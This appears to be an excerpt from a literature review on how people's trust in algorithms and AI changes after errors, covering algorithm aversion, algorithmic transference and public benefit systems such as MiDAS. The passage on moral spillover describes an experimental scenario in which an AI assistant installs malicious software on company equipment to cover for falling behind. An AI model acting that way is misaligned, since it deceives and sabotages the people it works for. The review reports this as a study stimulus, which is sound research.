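Studies that track people over repeated use often find that trust recovers if the system later performs well. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) followed people in an automated car from one intersection to the next. Their trust typically fell sharply when they first saw that the system was imperfect, then gradually recovered if there were no further lapses. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), which had 19 participants in each condition, trust fell after a robot violated it, then partly recovered even when the robot gave no explanation.

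Trust can grow even if a system keeps making errors. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) describes an experiment by Alzahrani and colleagues in which people reported more trust in a small humanoid robot and smiled more over several sessions, although its error rate stayed the same. Kahr and colleagues likewise found that logistics professionals trusted an AI planning system more over time. In a study by Nesset and colleagues, the first failure reduced trust more than later ones did, as the model would predict for people with little experience. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* suggests that people adapt more easily to a repeated, predictable fault than to varied ones.

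Repeated failures may still change what people do. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot carried out construction-style tasks. Trust in its deliveries rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a success, then fell below its starting level, to 57.0, after a failure. Ninety percent of participants were willing to let it try again after one failure, but only 63 percent after two. A second failure might therefore lower trust ratings only slightly further but still lead many people to stop relying on the system.

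The main evidence against recovery comes from a betting game. For *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed participants 60 answers from a simulated AI system, each with a confidence level. Participants judged whether each answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgment. In the control group, the system was right about 70 percent of the time and its confidence was a useful guide throughout. Another group saw ten normal answers, then five that were wrong but highly confident, then 45 normal ones.

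Those five answers lowered bets for the rest of the session. Up to question 40, the affected group bet 5.4 cents on average and the control group 6.6. In the last 20 questions, the affected group bet 5.3 cents and the control group 6.8, even though the affected group was by then judging the answers almost as accurately (90 percent against 92). A single confident error had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

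A person who counted right and wrong answers should have recovered some trust, because the system's overall accuracy would have risen from about 47 percent after the five errors to about 64 percent by the end. Participants may instead have concluded that the system's stated confidence could badly mislead them. The 45 later normal answers would do less to dispel that suspicion, since the first ten had also been normal. An official program that accuses people with unwarranted certainty could leave a similar doubt about its later decisions, even if they are more accurate. However, the game took less than seven minutes on average, so it cannot show whether the loss of trust would last for weeks or years.

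Seeing how decisions turn out can also raise trust. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which a total of 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met through speed dating would want a second date. Participants who learned the true outcome after each prediction followed the AI's advice more than those who did not. But after following advice that proved worse than their own first guess, participants trusted the AI significantly less in later tasks.

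These results depend on the participants seeing successes as well as failures. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation in which each failure had 1.5 times the effect of a success. When the robot succeeded 90 percent of the time, total losses of trust were still only 13 percent of total gains. No people took part, so the simulation demonstrates the arithmetic but is not evidence of how people behave.

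Most people who hear about a publicized failure do not use the system, so they have not experienced such a run of successes. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, extended the *a*/(*a* + *b*) model to include information from others. Thirty people worked in pairs, each with one of two drones, and told their partner how much they trusted it. In the extended model, a partner's report has more effect the more it differs from what the listener already believes and the more the listener trusts the partner. Including these reports reduced the model's error from 0.085 to 0.057 for one drone and from 0.107 to 0.082 for the other. Some improvement was likely anyway, because the extended model had more adjustable parameters.

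The partners in that experiment passed on both favorable and unfavorable impressions, whereas news coverage of government software is mostly about failures. In the model, a reader who relies only on this coverage keeps adding to *b* and never to *a*. Their trust would not recover after the agency fixed the program, however many correct decisions followed, unless they heard about the improvement and believed it.

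## Whether people punish machine errors more than human errors

Most experiments on trust asymmetry measured only trust in a machine, so they cannot show whether a person who made the same mistake would have lost as much trust. Researchers who compare the two use the term "algorithm aversion" for choosing a human over an algorithm that performs at least as well, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. People punish the machine more under some conditions, but under others they punish both equally or prefer the machine from the start.

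### The original experiments

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, participants played a university admissions officer. For each of a series of real business students, they read eight facts, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how well the student had done, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

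In a practice stage, one group made 15 predictions and learned the correct answers. A second group saw the model's predictions and the answers, a third made their own predictions and saw the model's and the answers, and a fourth skipped the stage. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. They earned $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

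In two more studies, participants ranked U.S. states by their number of departing airline passengers. A perfect answer earned $1, and each rank of error cost 15 cents. In another study, participants again predicted students' success, but they chose between the model and an earlier participant rather than between the model and themselves.

The model was consistently more accurate than people, whose errors were 15 to 29 percent larger in forecasts about students and 90 to 97 percent larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. The difference between people who saw both forecasters and people who never saw the model, converted from the published test results into effect sizes, was roughly 0.9 in the first study, 0.5 when the human was another participant, and 0.3 in the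 airline studies. Of the people who saw both, 83 percent had watched the model do better, and even among them the drop in betting on the model was significant in three of the four studies.

In the first study, the model's predictions would have earned $1.78 on average and the participants' own $1.38, so those who bet on themselves could expect a bonus more than a fifth smaller. In the larger airline study, the figures were 49 cents and 30 cents.

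Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. The table compares people who had seen neither forecaster with people who had seen only the one being rated.

| Task, and who the human was | Model, unseen | Model, seen | Human, unseen | Human, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, oneself | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| Airlines, oneself | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Airlines, oneself (larger study) | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
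| Students, another participant | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

Confidence in the model fell further in every row, although the humans made larger mistakes. The last row is the most relevant to public bodies, because citizens judge officials rather than themselves. In that row, confidence fell by 0.32 for the human and 0.44 for the model, a much smaller gap than in the first row. People may therefore seem harsher on machines partly because they are lenient about their own mistakes.

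Part of the harsher judgment of machines may also come from comparing a machine's known record with an imagined human one. In the first study, people who had seen only the model's results expected it to come within five percentiles 28 percent of the time and expected to do so themselves 33 percent of the time, though they had seen no results of their own. The bonuses imply that the true rates were about 18 percent for the model and 14 percent for the participants. Readers of a story about a faulty government program are in a similar position if the story does not say how often clerks make the same mistake. This cannot be the whole explanation, because people who had seen both sets of results expected the model to be accurate more often, 37 percent of the time against 32, and still tended to bet on themselves.

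### Errors that people only read about

Those participants watched the forecasts, whereas most people learn of a government failure from the news. *To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) came closer to that situation. It analyzed the answers of 709 people who had read that either an algorithm or a human had wrongly rejected a man named John for a job or a mortgage.

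On five-point scales, participants found the error less acceptable when an algorithm made it than when a person did (2.59 against 2.81, d of about 0.35) and felt somewhat worse about it (3.21 against 3.04, d of about 0.2). They blamed the algorithm less than the person, so their lower tolerance did not reflect a stronger moral judgment. They were also much more willing to stop using the algorithm than to fire the person (3.38 against 2.44), but firing is a harsher penalty because it takes away someone's livelihood.

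The difference disappeared when people were asked whether they would keep using the company. Their answers averaged 2.80 after an algorithm's error and 2.83 after an employee's. This is only one question about a fictional company, but it is a reason not to assume that harsher feelings about a machine will carry over to the organization behind it.

How badly the error hurt John did not affect the gap in acceptance or feelings. *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2026) found in a laboratory experiment that people were less willing to use an algorithm that was recognizably better than a human expert when the decision had serious consequences. The two results are compatible because Renier and colleagues varied the harm from an error that had already happened, while Filiz and colleagues varied the stakes before people chose. High stakes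 may make people more reluctant to hand a decision to a machine without making them judge it more harshly after an error.

### Expectations of near perfection

The most common explanation for the penalty is that people expect humans to make mistakes and machines to be almost perfect, so a machine's error surprises them more. Renier and colleagues describe an experiment by Prahl and Van Swol that fits this explanation. Participants made 14 forecasts about the management of surgical operations, with advice from either a computer or a person. The advice was good at first, and then everyone received one bad recommendation. Afterwards, participants advised by the computer reduced their use of the advice more than those advised by a person.

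Dietvorst and colleagues measured expectations in the larger airline study. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model actually got 6 right, and people got 2. People who had seen the model perform expected it to get 15 right, and those who had seen their own performance expected to get 8 right.

Participants' expectations of the forecasting model and of themselves both fell by half. The drop was larger in absolute terms for the model because participants had expected more of it. In the simple updating model, two forecasters with equally long records lose the same proportion of trust after the same failure. By that standard, these participants were no harsher toward the forecasting model than toward themselves.

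Other results count against the explanation that high expectations cause the penalty. In the first airline study, participants who had seen the model rated its performance almost exactly "as expected". Renier and colleagues tried to change expectations by telling some readers that such algorithms do better than humans and others that the two do equally well. Under this explanation, the first group should have reacted more harshly to the error, but its acceptance and feelings did not differ significantly from the second group's.

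Dietvorst and colleagues found no support for the idea that people choose a human because they want a chance of a perfect answer, even if it means more errors on average. Every group thought the model was more likely than the human to be exactly right. In the larger airline study, among people who expected more perfect answers from the model than from themselves, 63 percent bet on the model if they had not seen it perform and 55 percent if they had.

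### Doubts about whether machines learn

People may forgive a human's mistake because they expect the human to learn from it. Participants in a study by Dietvorst and colleagues rated the human forecaster better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, though they rated the model better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes.

If people punish machine errors more because they believe machines cannot learn, evidence that a machine can learn should reduce the penalty. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2021) tested this with an objective task that did not concern anyone personally. People relied equally on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers. A difference appeared once they knew the advisers and had seen them err, and it disappeared when the adviser showed it could learn.

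Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025), in *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, similarly found in experiments with 905 people that the preference for humans over AI was significantly weaker when both improved than when both had been consistently good. The tasks ranged from tattoo design to law and logistics.

People are often right to believe that government software will not learn from its mistakes. MiDAS, for example, would have kept averaging wages until somebody changed the program, whereas a caseworker who learns of a mistake might avoid it the next day. A person who hears of one such software error therefore has good reason to expect more. When software cannot learn, losing more trust in it than in a person is a reasonable response to the evidence, not a bias. An agency could address this doubt only by showing that its staff find errors and change the rules.

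### The human as the usual choice

People may also judge the machine more harshly because it is the newer option. There is a hint of this in the betting studies, where most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, as if that were the default.

*Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) tested the idea with 1,199 people in two experiments. In one, participants read about a state commission reviewing how a college selected its students. Some read that human admissions officers were the usual method, and others that an algorithm was. Both groups read that the usual method had been in place for ten years, that 85 percent of the field used it, and that the system depended on it.

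The commission then tested either a human officer or an algorithm on 100 old applications, 30 of them from students who had failed to graduate. Whichever was tested missed 16 of the 30. The second experiment had the same design but concerned factory checks on loudspeakers, and the human or algorithm missed 12 of 30 defective ones.

Participants rated how serious and worrying the error was on a scale from 1 to 6. They also chose whether humans or algorithms should do the job in future. The table shows the average rating and the share of people who still recommended whichever had made the error.

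| Task and usual method | Seriousness, algorithm erred | Seriousness, human erred | Still recommend algorithm | Still recommend human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, humans usual | 5.01 | 4.23 | 11% | 55% |
| Admissions, algorithm usual | 4.91 | 4.60 | 19% | 18% |
| Loudspeakers, humans usual | 5.36 | 4.68 | 6% | 48% |
| Loudspeakers, algorithm usual | 5.16 | 4.93 | 31% | 7% |

When humans were the usual method, people treated the algorithm far more harshly than a human for the same error. When the algorithm was called the usual method, the gap in recommendations disappeared for admissions and reversed for loudspeakers. On a separate question about whether the college or company should keep its usual method, the preference reversed in both experiments, with people more inclined to keep an algorithm that had erred than a human who had when the algorithm was usual.

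Their view of the error itself changed less. They still considered the error more serious when an algorithm made it, but the effect size fell from 0.7 or 0.8 to about 0.3, close to the difference in acceptance that Renier and colleagues found.

The preference for the usual method may be sensible. If most of a field has relied on a method for ten years and the system depends on it, replacing it is costly, and people may assume it works better than the alternative. The recommendation question also offered only two options, so participants who rejected the method that had erred had to recommend one whose results they had not seen. Being the usual method helped humans more than algorithms after an error. About half of the participants still recommended the human when a human was the usual method, but only 19 or 31 percent still recommended the algorithm when an algorithm was.

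Other research also suggests that the setting matters. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was small, at 0.23, but changing the context in which people encountered the algorithm had an effect of 0.55. One approach they consider promising is telling people how many others have found the algorithm useful.

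The reaction is therefore likely to be harshest when a program fails soon after replacing an agency's human staff, while people still think of the work as normally done by people. They may object less to the software itself if the same error occurs in a program the tax office has used for decades.

### When people prefer algorithms

The original experiments on algorithm aversion did not show a general dislike of algorithms, although the term is now often used to mean that. Logg, Minson and Moore point out in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that participants in those experiments preferred the model or were indifferent when they had not seen it perform. Their own experiments, which gave people no information about past accuracy, mostly showed a preference for algorithms.

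They measured how far people moved toward a piece of advice. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a second estimate. The weight on advice is

(second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people estimated a person's weight from a photograph. All of them received the same advice, 163 pounds, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. On average, people moved 45 percent of the way from their first guess toward the algorithm's advice and 30 percent of the way toward the people's, an effect size (d) of 0.42. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have moved to 152 on the algorithm's advice and to 149 on the people's.

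The preference also appeared in tasks that seem less suited to calculation. The figures were 37 and 21 percent when participants predicted how songs would rank on the pop chart, and 38 and 26 percent when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another. Logg and colleagues then asked 119 researchers to guess the results of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected the opposite preference.

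Logg and colleagues also reran the airline task from the original study without showing anyone the model's record. 88 percent of people chose the model over another participant, and 66 percent chose it over themselves. People who prefer human judgment in such choices may therefore do so mainly because the judgment is their own.

These results are consistent with the original experiments, because Logg and colleagues studied people who had not yet seen the algorithm fail. An agency might therefore introduce a program with little resistance and then face a sharp reaction to its first known error. But people do not always stop preferring an algorithm after seeing it make an error. Logg and colleagues cite work by Dijkstra in which people agreed more with an argument from a computer system than with the same argument from a human, and still did after the system had erred.

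### The conditions for aversion and appreciation

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that preferences depend on whether people think AI is more capable than humans at the task and whether they think the task requires attention to the individual. People preferred AI (d = 0.27) when it seemed more capable and individual attention seemed unnecessary, and preferred humans (d = 0.50) in all other cases.

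A supplementary analysis splits the ratings of capability and individual attention at their medians, dividing the evidence into four groups. A positive d in the table means people preferred AI. The last column gives the range expected to contain the effect in 80 percent of comparable new settings.

| Perceived capability of AI | Perceived need for individual attention | d | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
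| High | Low | 0.20 | −0.26 to 0.66 |
| High | High | −0.36 | −0.88 to 0.15 |
| Low | High | −0.40 | −1.15 to 0.35 |
| Low | Low | −0.70 | −1.87 to 0.46 |

All four ranges include zero, so an agency could not be sure whether people would prefer its program or a human, even if it knew how they would rate the program on both questions.

The framework still helps explain why people might accept one part of an automated system and object to another. Adding up a claimant's weekly benefits seems like a task for a computer, and few people would want individual attention to the arithmetic, but deciding whether the claimant lied seems to require someone who will listen to an explanation. MiDAS did both, and its most notorious errors were in deciding whether claimants had lied.

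Most of this evidence measures a general preference rather than a reaction to failure. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists five reasons why people avoid algorithms. One is "asymmetrical forgiveness", a stronger negative reaction to an algorithm's error than to a human's. The others are a desire for control, moral or emotional unease, a belief that human experts have special knowledge, and ignorance of why algorithms perform well. These four can apply before an algorithm has made an error. If a survey after a scandal finds that people want humans to decide, many of them may have held that preference before the scandal.

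Sunstein and Gaffe also note that preferring humans is a mistake only if the algorithm is better. It was better in the betting studies, but in a benefits scandal the public usually can't compare the program with the staff it replaced, and the program may well have been worse.

### Blatant mistakes

The type of mistake may matter more than who made it. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, 2026) reports four experiments on errors that even people with little expertise confidently recognize. In the first, participants avoided an algorithm that made such errors, but the effect was weaker when the researchers had increased the participants' expertise.

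Two other experiments compared blatant errors with errors that were just as wrong but harder to spot. One used a model that estimated quantities, and the other used a large language model on a reasoning task. In both, people avoided the algorithm more after blatant errors. They similarly avoided another person who had made a blatant mistake. The remaining experiment directly replicated an influential study of algorithm aversion, and its results suggest that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion there too.

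People may apply the same standard to humans and machines, but machines more often make the kind of mistake that looks inexcusable. This is the strongest challenge to the idea that people hold machines to a special standard. A caseworker who read a claimant's statement that an error was unintentional would probably hesitate before recording the case as deliberate fraud, but MiDAS recorded such cases as fraud automatically. An experiment that gives the human and the machine the same error removes this difference, though it may account for much of the public's reaction outside the laboratory.

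The errors that most reduce people's willingness to rely on a system also seem more likely to reach the news. The invented citations in official documents, for example, were blatant mistakes that anyone could check. A program with a good overall record could therefore lose more trust over one absurd answer than a worse program loses over many subtle errors.

Müller-Trede and colleagues found that people avoided humans and algorithms to a similar degree in two tasks that involved estimating and reasoning, but neither task concerned a decision about someone's life. Tariq and colleagues used scenarios that did, and found that people considered the algorithm's error more serious than a human's in every condition. People may therefore still punish machines somewhat more than humans for identical mistakes.

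### Growing familiarity with AI

The penalty for machine errors might shrink as algorithms become the usual way of doing more tasks. The best evidence that general resistance to AI is weakening comes from *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which combines 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people over two decades of consumer research. On average, people responded slightly more negatively to AI than to the alternative (d = −0.21), but negative responses have decreased over time.

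*Not all AI is created equal* also found smaller effects in studies that more closely resembled real life. Experiments that use short invented stories, including some of those above, may therefore overstate how strongly people would react to real events.

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* found stronger aversion in countries where more people use the internet and have higher education, which is some evidence against the idea that exposure to technology reliably makes people more tolerant. Countries differ in many other ways, though, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of familiarity. The articles listed in the paper's supplement also date from 2000 to 2022, so they provide little evidence about people who now use chatbots every day.

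Neither analysis isolates how people react to errors. People could become more willing to use AI yet remain just as angry when it fails. Regular use might make them more tolerant of errors, but it might also make them quicker to recognize a blatant one in a government document. The experiments on the usual method suggest that the demand to replace a faulty algorithm will weaken sooner than the feeling that its error was serious.

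### People who cannot choose

People in the betting and advice experiments could punish an algorithm by ignoring it, but someone claiming unemployment benefits usually cannot. Claimants who lose trust in a program may appeal more often, complain to a representative or support a party that promises to scrap it. No experiment on the use of advice measures these responses. The admissions scenario comes closer, because participants said what a state should do rather than what they would use themselves.

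The evidence on choice applies more directly to an agency's own staff, who can often override a program or disregard its advice. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to bet on the model over another participant than over themselves. They suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whose judgment the algorithm threatens to replace, though they are comparing two separate studies.

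Logg and colleagues also tested 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the U.S. government. The professionals gave less weight to advice from any source than ordinary participants did, so their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants who had received the same advice from an algorithm. The professionals had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. A caseworker who has seen a program flag an innocent person may be even less inclined to follow it, including when it is right.

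## How distrust spreads from one system to others and to the agency

The betting and advice experiments mostly measured what people thought of the adviser they had watched. Someone in Ohio who hears about MiDAS will never deal with it, but may one day deal with a program Ohio runs. The total damage from a publicized failure depends partly on whether that person also comes to distrust Ohio's program and the agency behind it.

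Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 preregistered experiments with 3,724 participants. They found that people who read about an algorithm's failure were more inclined to expect another algorithm to fail than people who read about a person's failure were to expect another person to fail. This effect, which they named algorithmic transference, differs from algorithm aversion because it concerns a system that nobody has yet seen make a mistake.

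### From one state to another

In the first experiment, 205 people read an article adapted from a real news story about Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and had been receiving 56 hours of home care a week from the state of Arkansas. In 2016 the state used an algorithm to recalculate her hours, and it cut them to 32 without explanation. One group read this version, and the other read the same article with "a person" in place of "an algorithm". The first group then rated how likely an algorithm working for Kentucky was to get disability benefits wrong, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The second group answered the same question about a person.

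The algorithm in Kentucky received an average rating of 5.32, compared with 4.84 for the person in Kentucky, an effect size (d) of 0.36. The effect was almost the same size (d = 0.35) in a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans who read about errors in Universal Credit, a British benefit, and then judged Social Security calculations in Arkansas.

A third group of 202 people had trained or worked in computing or high technology. They read about the Michigan fraud accusations through the story of a couple who lost their tax refunds and filed for bankruptcy, then judged fraud checks in their own state. Their gap was similar (d = 0.34), so technical experience did not seem to stop people from generalizing. In nearly all the later experiments, d was between 0.3 and 0.65.

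### Why people treat algorithms as alike

Longoni and colleagues explain the gap with the finding from social psychology that people tend to see more variety within their own group than within other groups. When 300 people rated how far various government workers and algorithms belonged to their own group, the workers averaged 5.34 out of 7 and the algorithms 1.86. If people see all algorithms as alike, they will treat one algorithm's failure as evidence about the rest, but a clerk's failure mainly as evidence about that clerk.

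In an experiment, 502 people read that most of the unemployment benefits calculated by either an algorithm or a person in Michigan were wrong. They then expected more errors from another algorithm in Arkansas than from another person there (5.44 against 4.77). They also thought that algorithms doing such work were more alike than people doing it (5.60 against 4.46). Perceived similarity statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected errors, but participants gave both ratings in the same survey, so this analysis cannot establish that one caused the other. Scores on a 16-question quiz about AI and algorithms made no detectable difference to the gap.

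Another experiment gives stronger evidence because it changed how similar the algorithms seemed. Some of its 403 participants read that states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms "share very few similarities". Without this statement, expected errors averaged 5.28 for the algorithm and 4.39 for the person. With it, the averages were 4.64 and 4.45, and the gap between them was not statistically significant. A matching statement about people had no effect on the ratings of people.

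This suggests an agency could limit the damage from a failure elsewhere by explaining how its own system differs. But the statement in the experiment was unusually forceful. In a separate check, it lowered the perceived similarity of the algorithms from 5.34 to 2.63. Participants also had no reason to doubt it, whereas the public may suspect an agency of exaggerating the differences to defend its own program.

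In another experiment, 400 people first rated their discomfort with new technology from 1 to 5. The tendency to generalize more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's was statistically significant only among those who scored above 3.17, slightly below the average of 3.41. For people who are comfortable with technology, news about a faulty program may spread distrust no further than news about a bad clerk.

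### Human oversight as a remedy

The gap also disappeared when a person made the final decision. Longoni and colleagues told 304 people that most of Michigan's disability benefit calculations had been wrong, then asked them to imagine a system in Ohio. When an algorithm had failed in Michigan and another would make the final decision in Ohio, expected errors averaged 5.39. The average was 4.30 when Ohio's algorithm would make only a first calculation and a person would decide. That was not significantly different from the average of 4.60 when a person had failed in Michigan and another person would decide in Ohio.

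Longoni and colleagues had predicted this result because they thought people would no longer see a human and an algorithm together as an outside group. A simpler explanation is that participants expected the person to catch the algorithm's mistakes. They may have distrusted Ohio's algorithm just as much but thought its errors would do less harm.

If people are reassured simply because a human is part of the system, an agency might only need to name a responsible official. If they are counting on the official to catch errors, they will be reassured only while they believe that the check works. Many of the fraud findings that Michigan later reversed had gone to an investigator, so human involvement did not guarantee sound decisions. The experiment did not test how people react when they learn that a system failed despite having a human in charge. Such news might make promises of human oversight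 less convincing at other agencies too.

### Willingness to apply for help

People who cannot choose between a clerk and a program can still decide not to apply. Longoni and colleagues therefore asked participants in three experiments whether they would apply for a service they needed if their own state used an algorithm or a person. The table shows average ratings out of 7. The original willingness scale ran from likely to unlikely, so it is reversed here to make higher numbers mean greater willingness.

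| Service | Expected errors, algorithm | Expected errors, person | Willingness to apply, algorithm | Willingness to apply, person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.77 | 4.85 | 5.37 |
| Aid to families with children | 5.24 | 4.24 | 4.03 | 5.07 |
| Consumer protection | 5.32 | 4.40 | 3.64 | 4.44 |

The effect on willingness was small for disability benefits (d = 0.27) and medium for the other two services (d = 0.55 and 0.52). Participants in the family aid experiment were pregnant or had children under 18, so their answers are more informative than those of people who could never qualify. But they were describing what they would do in an imagined emergency. A parent who has run out of money may apply whatever they think of the algorithm, because only the state provides the benefit.

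Expected errors explain only part of this reluctance. They statistically accounted for about a quarter of the difference in willingness for disability benefits and consumer protection, and 30 percent for family aid. Participants may also have disliked the idea of an algorithm handling their case, and might have disliked it even without reading about a failure.

### Trust in an agency that uses the same kind of tool

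One experiment directly measured trust in a public body. The 200 participants read that an algorithm or a person working for the police in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had failed at monitoring and preventing child abuse. They then rated how much they would trust the Rhode Island police department if it used an algorithm or a person for this work. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 with an algorithm and 4.02 with a person. The effect size of 1.13 is the largest that Longoni and colleagues report for any consequence of transference.

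This result is weaker evidence of damage to institutions than it first appears. The question was about Rhode Island, so it did not measure how much trust the Allegheny County police lost through their own failure. Respondents also rated their trust in the department on the assumption that it used the tool, so someone could give a rating of 2 and still trust the same officers to investigate a burglary. As with willingness to apply, expected errors accounted for only about a quarter of the gap.

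Another experiment compared how much distrust spreads from one algorithm to another, from one person to another and from one brand to another. The 299 participants read about the same unemployment benefits scandal, blamed on an algorithm, a person or a brand, and judged whether a second algorithm, person or brand would make such mistakes. The average ratings were 5.14 for the algorithm, 4.46 for the person and 4.21 for the brand. Participants mostly attributed the brand's decisions to people. If public agencies resemble brands in this respect, blaming "an algorithm" in a headline could damage trust in other agencies' systems more than blaming the agency by name.

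The organization at fault may still suffer no more than it would from a human error, judging by the answers to Renier and colleagues' question about staying with a company.

### The missing comparison

Longoni and colleagues interpret their results as showing that failures spread further between algorithms than between people. To measure this fully, they would have needed two more groups who read about no failure. Let *A*₁ be the average rating of a new algorithm after another algorithm has failed, and *A*₀ the rating that people would give it without any such news. Let *P*₁ and *P*₀ be the same ratings for a person. The extra effect of the algorithm's failure is then

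(*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*P*₁ − *P*₀)

The experiments measured trust only after a failure by the algorithm (*A*₁) or the person (*P*₁). In the child abuse experiment, both groups read about a failure. If, without this news, people would have rated their trust at 3.00 for a police department that relied on an algorithm and 4.50 for one that relied on a person, then each failure lowered trust by 0.48, and the whole 1.50-point gap reflects a prior dislike of algorithms in this kind of police work. If both ratings would have been 4.50, then the algorithm's failure lowered trust by 1.98, about four times as much as the person's. The published averages are consistent with both possibilities.

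People may already have disliked the use of an algorithm in this case, because protecting children seems to need attention to the individual, and people tend to prefer humans for such tasks. They are less likely to dislike every government use of algorithms. *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* (Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, 2018) found that people trusted algorithms quite highly compared with other sources of advice, even when they knew little about the algorithms.

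The experiment that described algorithms as different from one another also suggests that prior dislike is not the full explanation. If participants had expected any algorithm to calculate benefits badly, learning that algorithms differ should not have closed the gap. However, the gap appeared mainly among people who were uncomfortable with technology, as would be expected if prior dislike were the cause. Some transference in benefits cases therefore seems likely, but its size is uncertain, and the figure for trust in the police could mostly reflect prior dislike.

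The experiments also compared the algorithm with an unrealistic human. Participants read about "a person" who calculated benefits for a state, or even for Britain's Universal Credit system, and got most of them wrong, but no individual clerk does that job. Readers who accepted the story probably pictured one exceptionally incompetent employee, and had little reason to expect the next state to have hired someone just as bad. A fairer comparison would describe an office whose staff all followed the same faulty instructions. People might generalize from that office to others nearly as readily as they do from one algorithm to another.

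### Moral judgments of all AIs

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) included the groups that the transference experiments lacked. It studied moral spillover, in which one individual's conduct changes people's moral view of others. Participants read about a company assistant that was either an AI or a human. In the harmful version, the assistant installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. In the neutral version, the assistant installed ordinary software needed for its work.

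Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely assistants of that kind were to act immorally. In a second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. The first experiment had 720 participants and the second had 684. The last two rows of the table come from the second experiment and show the ratings for the group Ezal belonged to.

| Group judged | After neutral act | After harmful act | Change |
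|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In the first experiment, the harmful act lowered people's opinion of both chatbots and human assistants, by amounts that did not differ significantly. In the second, it affected opinion of AIs but not of humans. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as a uniform group, as Longoni and colleagues proposed. But they did not test this explanation, and the second experiment, unlike the first, named the assistant, asked about a much broader group and had participants judge both humans and AIs.

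How broadly the group is defined matters for public bodies. One dishonest caseworker might change people's view of caseworkers, but few people would change their view of all humanity. The comparison between chatbot and human assistants is closer to the caseworker example, and in that comparison distrust spread within both groups.

The table also shows why the experiment needed a neutral group. Even after the harmful act, participants considered AIs less likely than humans to behave immorally (3.61 against 4.15). Without the neutral group, the results would have suggested that people were harsher toward humans, even though the harmful act changed only their view of AIs.

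The scenario differs from most government failures because the AI intended to do harm. MiDAS had no intentions, and its errors were closer to incompetence than sabotage. The results may be more relevant to stories in which an AI system appears to lie or work against its operator.

### Unrelated algorithms and new tasks

Distrust can also spread when people use the systems themselves. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, designed an experiment to test whether people who got poor help from an algorithm on one task would avoid unrelated algorithms on other tasks. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports that they did. The proposed reason is that a bad experience lowers people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together, which would allow distrust to spread even between algorithms that people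 do not consider alike.

Biswas and colleagues studied a single AI system that performed different tasks. Their 240 participants used a simulated assistant, which had a fixed accuracy in each task, to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Participants estimated its accuracy and decided whether to accept its answers or act on their own.

Their estimates partly carried over from one task to the next. If someone's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate in the next was 3 to 4 points higher. By that measure, a disappointing experience that lowered an estimate from 80 to 50 percent would lower the first estimate in the next task by 9 to 12 points.

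Participants then revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule implies they should. Low expectations could therefore last well into a task the system does well. If an agency's chatbot gives someone bad advice about parking permits, they may reject its correct advice about taxes for some time.

Some evidence suggests that these reactions are limited to AI. In *Recalled AI Experiences Shift Evaluations of AI but Not of Humans*, Dan and Hoshino asked people to recall specific experiences with AI, such as satisfying ones. Doing so changed how they evaluated AI but not how they evaluated humans. People might still trust an agency's human staff after they stop trusting its software.

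### When the person fails and the AI does not

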